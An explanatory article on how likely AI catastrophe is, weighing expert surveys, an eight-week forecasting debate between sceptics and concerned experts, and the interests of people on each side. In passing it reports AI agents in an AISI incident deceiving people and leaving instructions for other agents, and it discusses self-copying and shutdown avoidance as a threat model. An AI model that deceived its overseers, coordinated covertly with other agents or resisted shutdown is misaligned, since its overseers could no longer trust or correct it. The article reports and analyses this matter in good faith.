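Whether the objection applies to AI depends on how likely the danger is. Kaplan compares the risk to aliens landing tomorrow. If he is right, the worry resembles the mugger's promise, and the money would be better spent on guarding against nuclear war or biological weapons, which he considers real threats. But a 1% risk is far larger than one in a quadrillion, and the objection would not apply to it. Airlines would reasonably refuse to fly an aircraft with a 1% chance of crashing.

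It also matters whether anything supports the estimate besides the size of the disaster. The mugger offers no evidence, whereas AISI's tests are some evidence that systems can deceive people and break into networks. But the tests do not show whether the risk of a catastrophe is 5% or 0.05%, and people are poor at telling such small probabilities apart. It is therefore sensible to check whether a proposal would still be worthwhile if the true risk were a hundred times smaller than the estimate. The $10 billion programme passes this check if it still removes a hundredth of the risk, because it would save 800 lives at $12.5 million each, just under the regulators' limit. The five-year halt fails because removing all of a 0.05% risk would save only 400,000 lives.

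### What surveys of experts found

The most quoted survey of AI researchers is from late 2023 and was published in 2024 by Katja Grace and colleagues. They invited people who had recently presented papers at leading AI conferences or published in a leading journal, and 2,778 people, about 15%, replied. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) reports that between 37.8% and 51.4% of respondents, depending on the question, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives the exact wording and numbers for one of these questions, and the table compares them with more recent results.

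| Who answered | What they judged | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1,321 AI authors, 2023 | "Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, May–June 2026 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills over 10% of people, by 2100 | Median 2% if progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
| The same panel | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage, by 2050 | Median 62% |
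| MIT panel of 272 experts, published June 2026 | Catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities, by 2030 | 21.5% |
| 103 AI researchers, October 2026 | Self-improving AI as a major risk to humanity within five years | 30.4% very plausible, 7.8% not at all plausible |

Experts' estimates of AI risk depend heavily on how they define disaster, so headlines about them are easy to misread. The MIT panel counted more than a million deaths as a catastrophe, but also losses of more than $100 billion or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn* (2026). The panel's estimate of a 21.5% chance of catastrophe by 2030, given in NDTV Profit's *AI Could Create Catastrophic Risks By 2030*, therefore covers all of these outcomes, not just mass death. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts put the chance of a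 catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid.

Small changes in wording also affect experts' answers. Grace and colleagues asked another group of respondents about extinction or disempowerment resulting from humans being unable to control AI. The median answer was 10%, twice the median for the question in the table, although this question covers only some of the ways AI could cause the same outcome. The median year by which machines had an even chance of outperforming people at every task was 2047, but for being able to take over every occupation it was 2116, even though a machine that can do every task can presumably do every job. AI Impacts, which runs the survey, says in its *FAQ* that it keeps several wordings of the same question because earlier answers proved so sensitive to them.

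Only 15% of the researchers invited to the survey responded, so the sample could be quite unrepresentative. People who worry about AI may have been more likely to respond, although Grace and colleagues paid respondents, which should have attracted some who did not care about the topic. Selection can be very strong when people volunteer because of the topic. Before a public event about AI risk at Harvard began, the audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment fell in the 40% to 60% range, compared with 5% for the surveyed researchers.

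A panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society, surveyed 475 people for its 2025 report on the future of AI research. About 76% thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI, and more than 70% opposed halting research on AGI until people could fully control it. Sceptics often quote the first result, but it concerns only scaling, and a person can doubt that scaling will produce AGI while expecting another method to do so within a decade.

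The survey from October 2026 is the newest but has only 103 respondents. Even if they were a random sample, which is doubtful for an online survey by a technology publication, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), 48.5% of respondents expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. This is compatible with the worrying answer in the table, because a person can think a technology will probably turn out well and still see a serious chance of disaster.

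The surveys show that concern about extinction is common among AI researchers. They are much weaker evidence of how likely extinction is. As *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) points out, experts necessarily lack a track record of predicting AGI.

### Eight weeks of argument

If the two sides disagreed mainly because they had not heard each other's arguments, a long discussion should bring them closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 with 11 sceptics and 11 concerned participants. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters, and the concerned group consisted of experts on AI or its risks. For eight weeks they read background material, debated online and on video calls, and made forecasts. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

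At the start, the median sceptic gave a 0.10% chance of AI causing an existential catastrophe (human extinction or something similarly severe) by 2100, and the median concerned participant gave 25%. By the end, the figures were 0.12% and 20%. Participants could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding does not explain the gap.

A belief that human thinking will always stay ahead doesn't explain the disagreement, because both the sceptics and the concerned group thought it very likely that by 2100 AI would exceed human intellectual performance in more than 95% of economically important fields. The median probability was 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the concerned group. They differed about what would follow. The concerned group expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450.

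Four disagreements accounted for much of the gap between the sceptics and the concerned group: how long AI would take to become far better than people at everything relevant, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to extinction, how hard it would be even for an advanced AI to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. These disagreements reflected different starting points. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the fact that the arrival of humans, a more intelligent species, had driven many large mammals to extinction. The concerned group was also more willing to trust arguments with several steps, which the sceptics doubted could predict much.

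The sceptics' doubt is reasonable. If an argument has five steps and each is 80% likely to hold given the ones before, the argument has only a 33% chance of being right. But 33% is far above 0.12%. For five steps to give a figure that low, each would need to be only about 26% likely on average. And a conclusion can be true even if one argument for it fails, because it may be true for other reasons.

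The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low human well-being within the next thousand years, and the concerned group gave 40%. Many sceptics regarded their own low estimates for this century as worryingly high.

Participants also looked for events before 2030 that would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown without human help, but participants expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap. The sceptics said that real demonstrations would move them more than theory. AISI's incident demonstrated part of what they asked for, since its agents deceived people and left instructions that other agents used, but they did not break out of their test environment or resist being shut down.

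The study had only 22 participants, so it cannot show how sceptics and worried experts in general would behave. The participants were also debating the AI of 2023, before agents could do a day's work alone. Still, the study is a good reason to doubt that another argument or robot video will settle the disagreement.

### Interests and selection

Staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that funded the study, and others in the effective altruism movement helped choose the concerned participants. The movement has long treated AI as a leading danger, so the group's 20% figure fairly represents what worried experts think, but not what AI experts in general think. The superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that usually resolve within a few years, where expecting little change is a good strategy. That habit may mislead them if AI is an exception.

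Selection also affects who works at the AI companies. People who think AI is mostly hype seldom go to work on superintelligence, and those who think nobody should build it tend to stay away or leave. The remaining staff are likely to believe that AI will be enormously powerful and that their involvement makes it safer. Hubinger's job exists because of the risk he warns about. His estimate may still be right, but Anthropic's employees, like the audience at Harvard, are not a random sample of informed opinion.

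Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* accuses the industry of encouraging a myth of geniuses whose creations are so powerful that they might end the world. It quotes the linguist Emily Bender, who complains about how the news decides who counts as an expert. A warning can double as an advertisement, but this explains some warnings better than others. Coxon gave up his job and denied that the fear was a marketing stunt, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely. The warnings can also hurt the industry. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar said they planned to introduce a bill to ban superintelligence, and Sanders cited the companies' own admissions in support.

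Sceptics have interests too. Ng was building commercial AI for Baidu when he compared the danger to overpopulation on Mars, and fear of AI could have brought regulation that slowed his work. LeCun runs a company whose approach competes with language models, so he gains if investors believe those models are a dead end. Kaplan has founded several technology companies. People on both sides may find a reputation harder to give up than money, since someone who has spent ten years calling the danger urgent, or absurd, would be embarrassed to change their mind.

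Knowing someone's interests is mainly useful when we have to take their word for something, as with Hubinger's 10% or Kaplan's comparison with aliens, and much less useful when other people can check the evidence. AISI's importance also grows with public concern, but it published an account of its agents' behaviour that included its own mistakes, and it intends to have METR review the incident independently.
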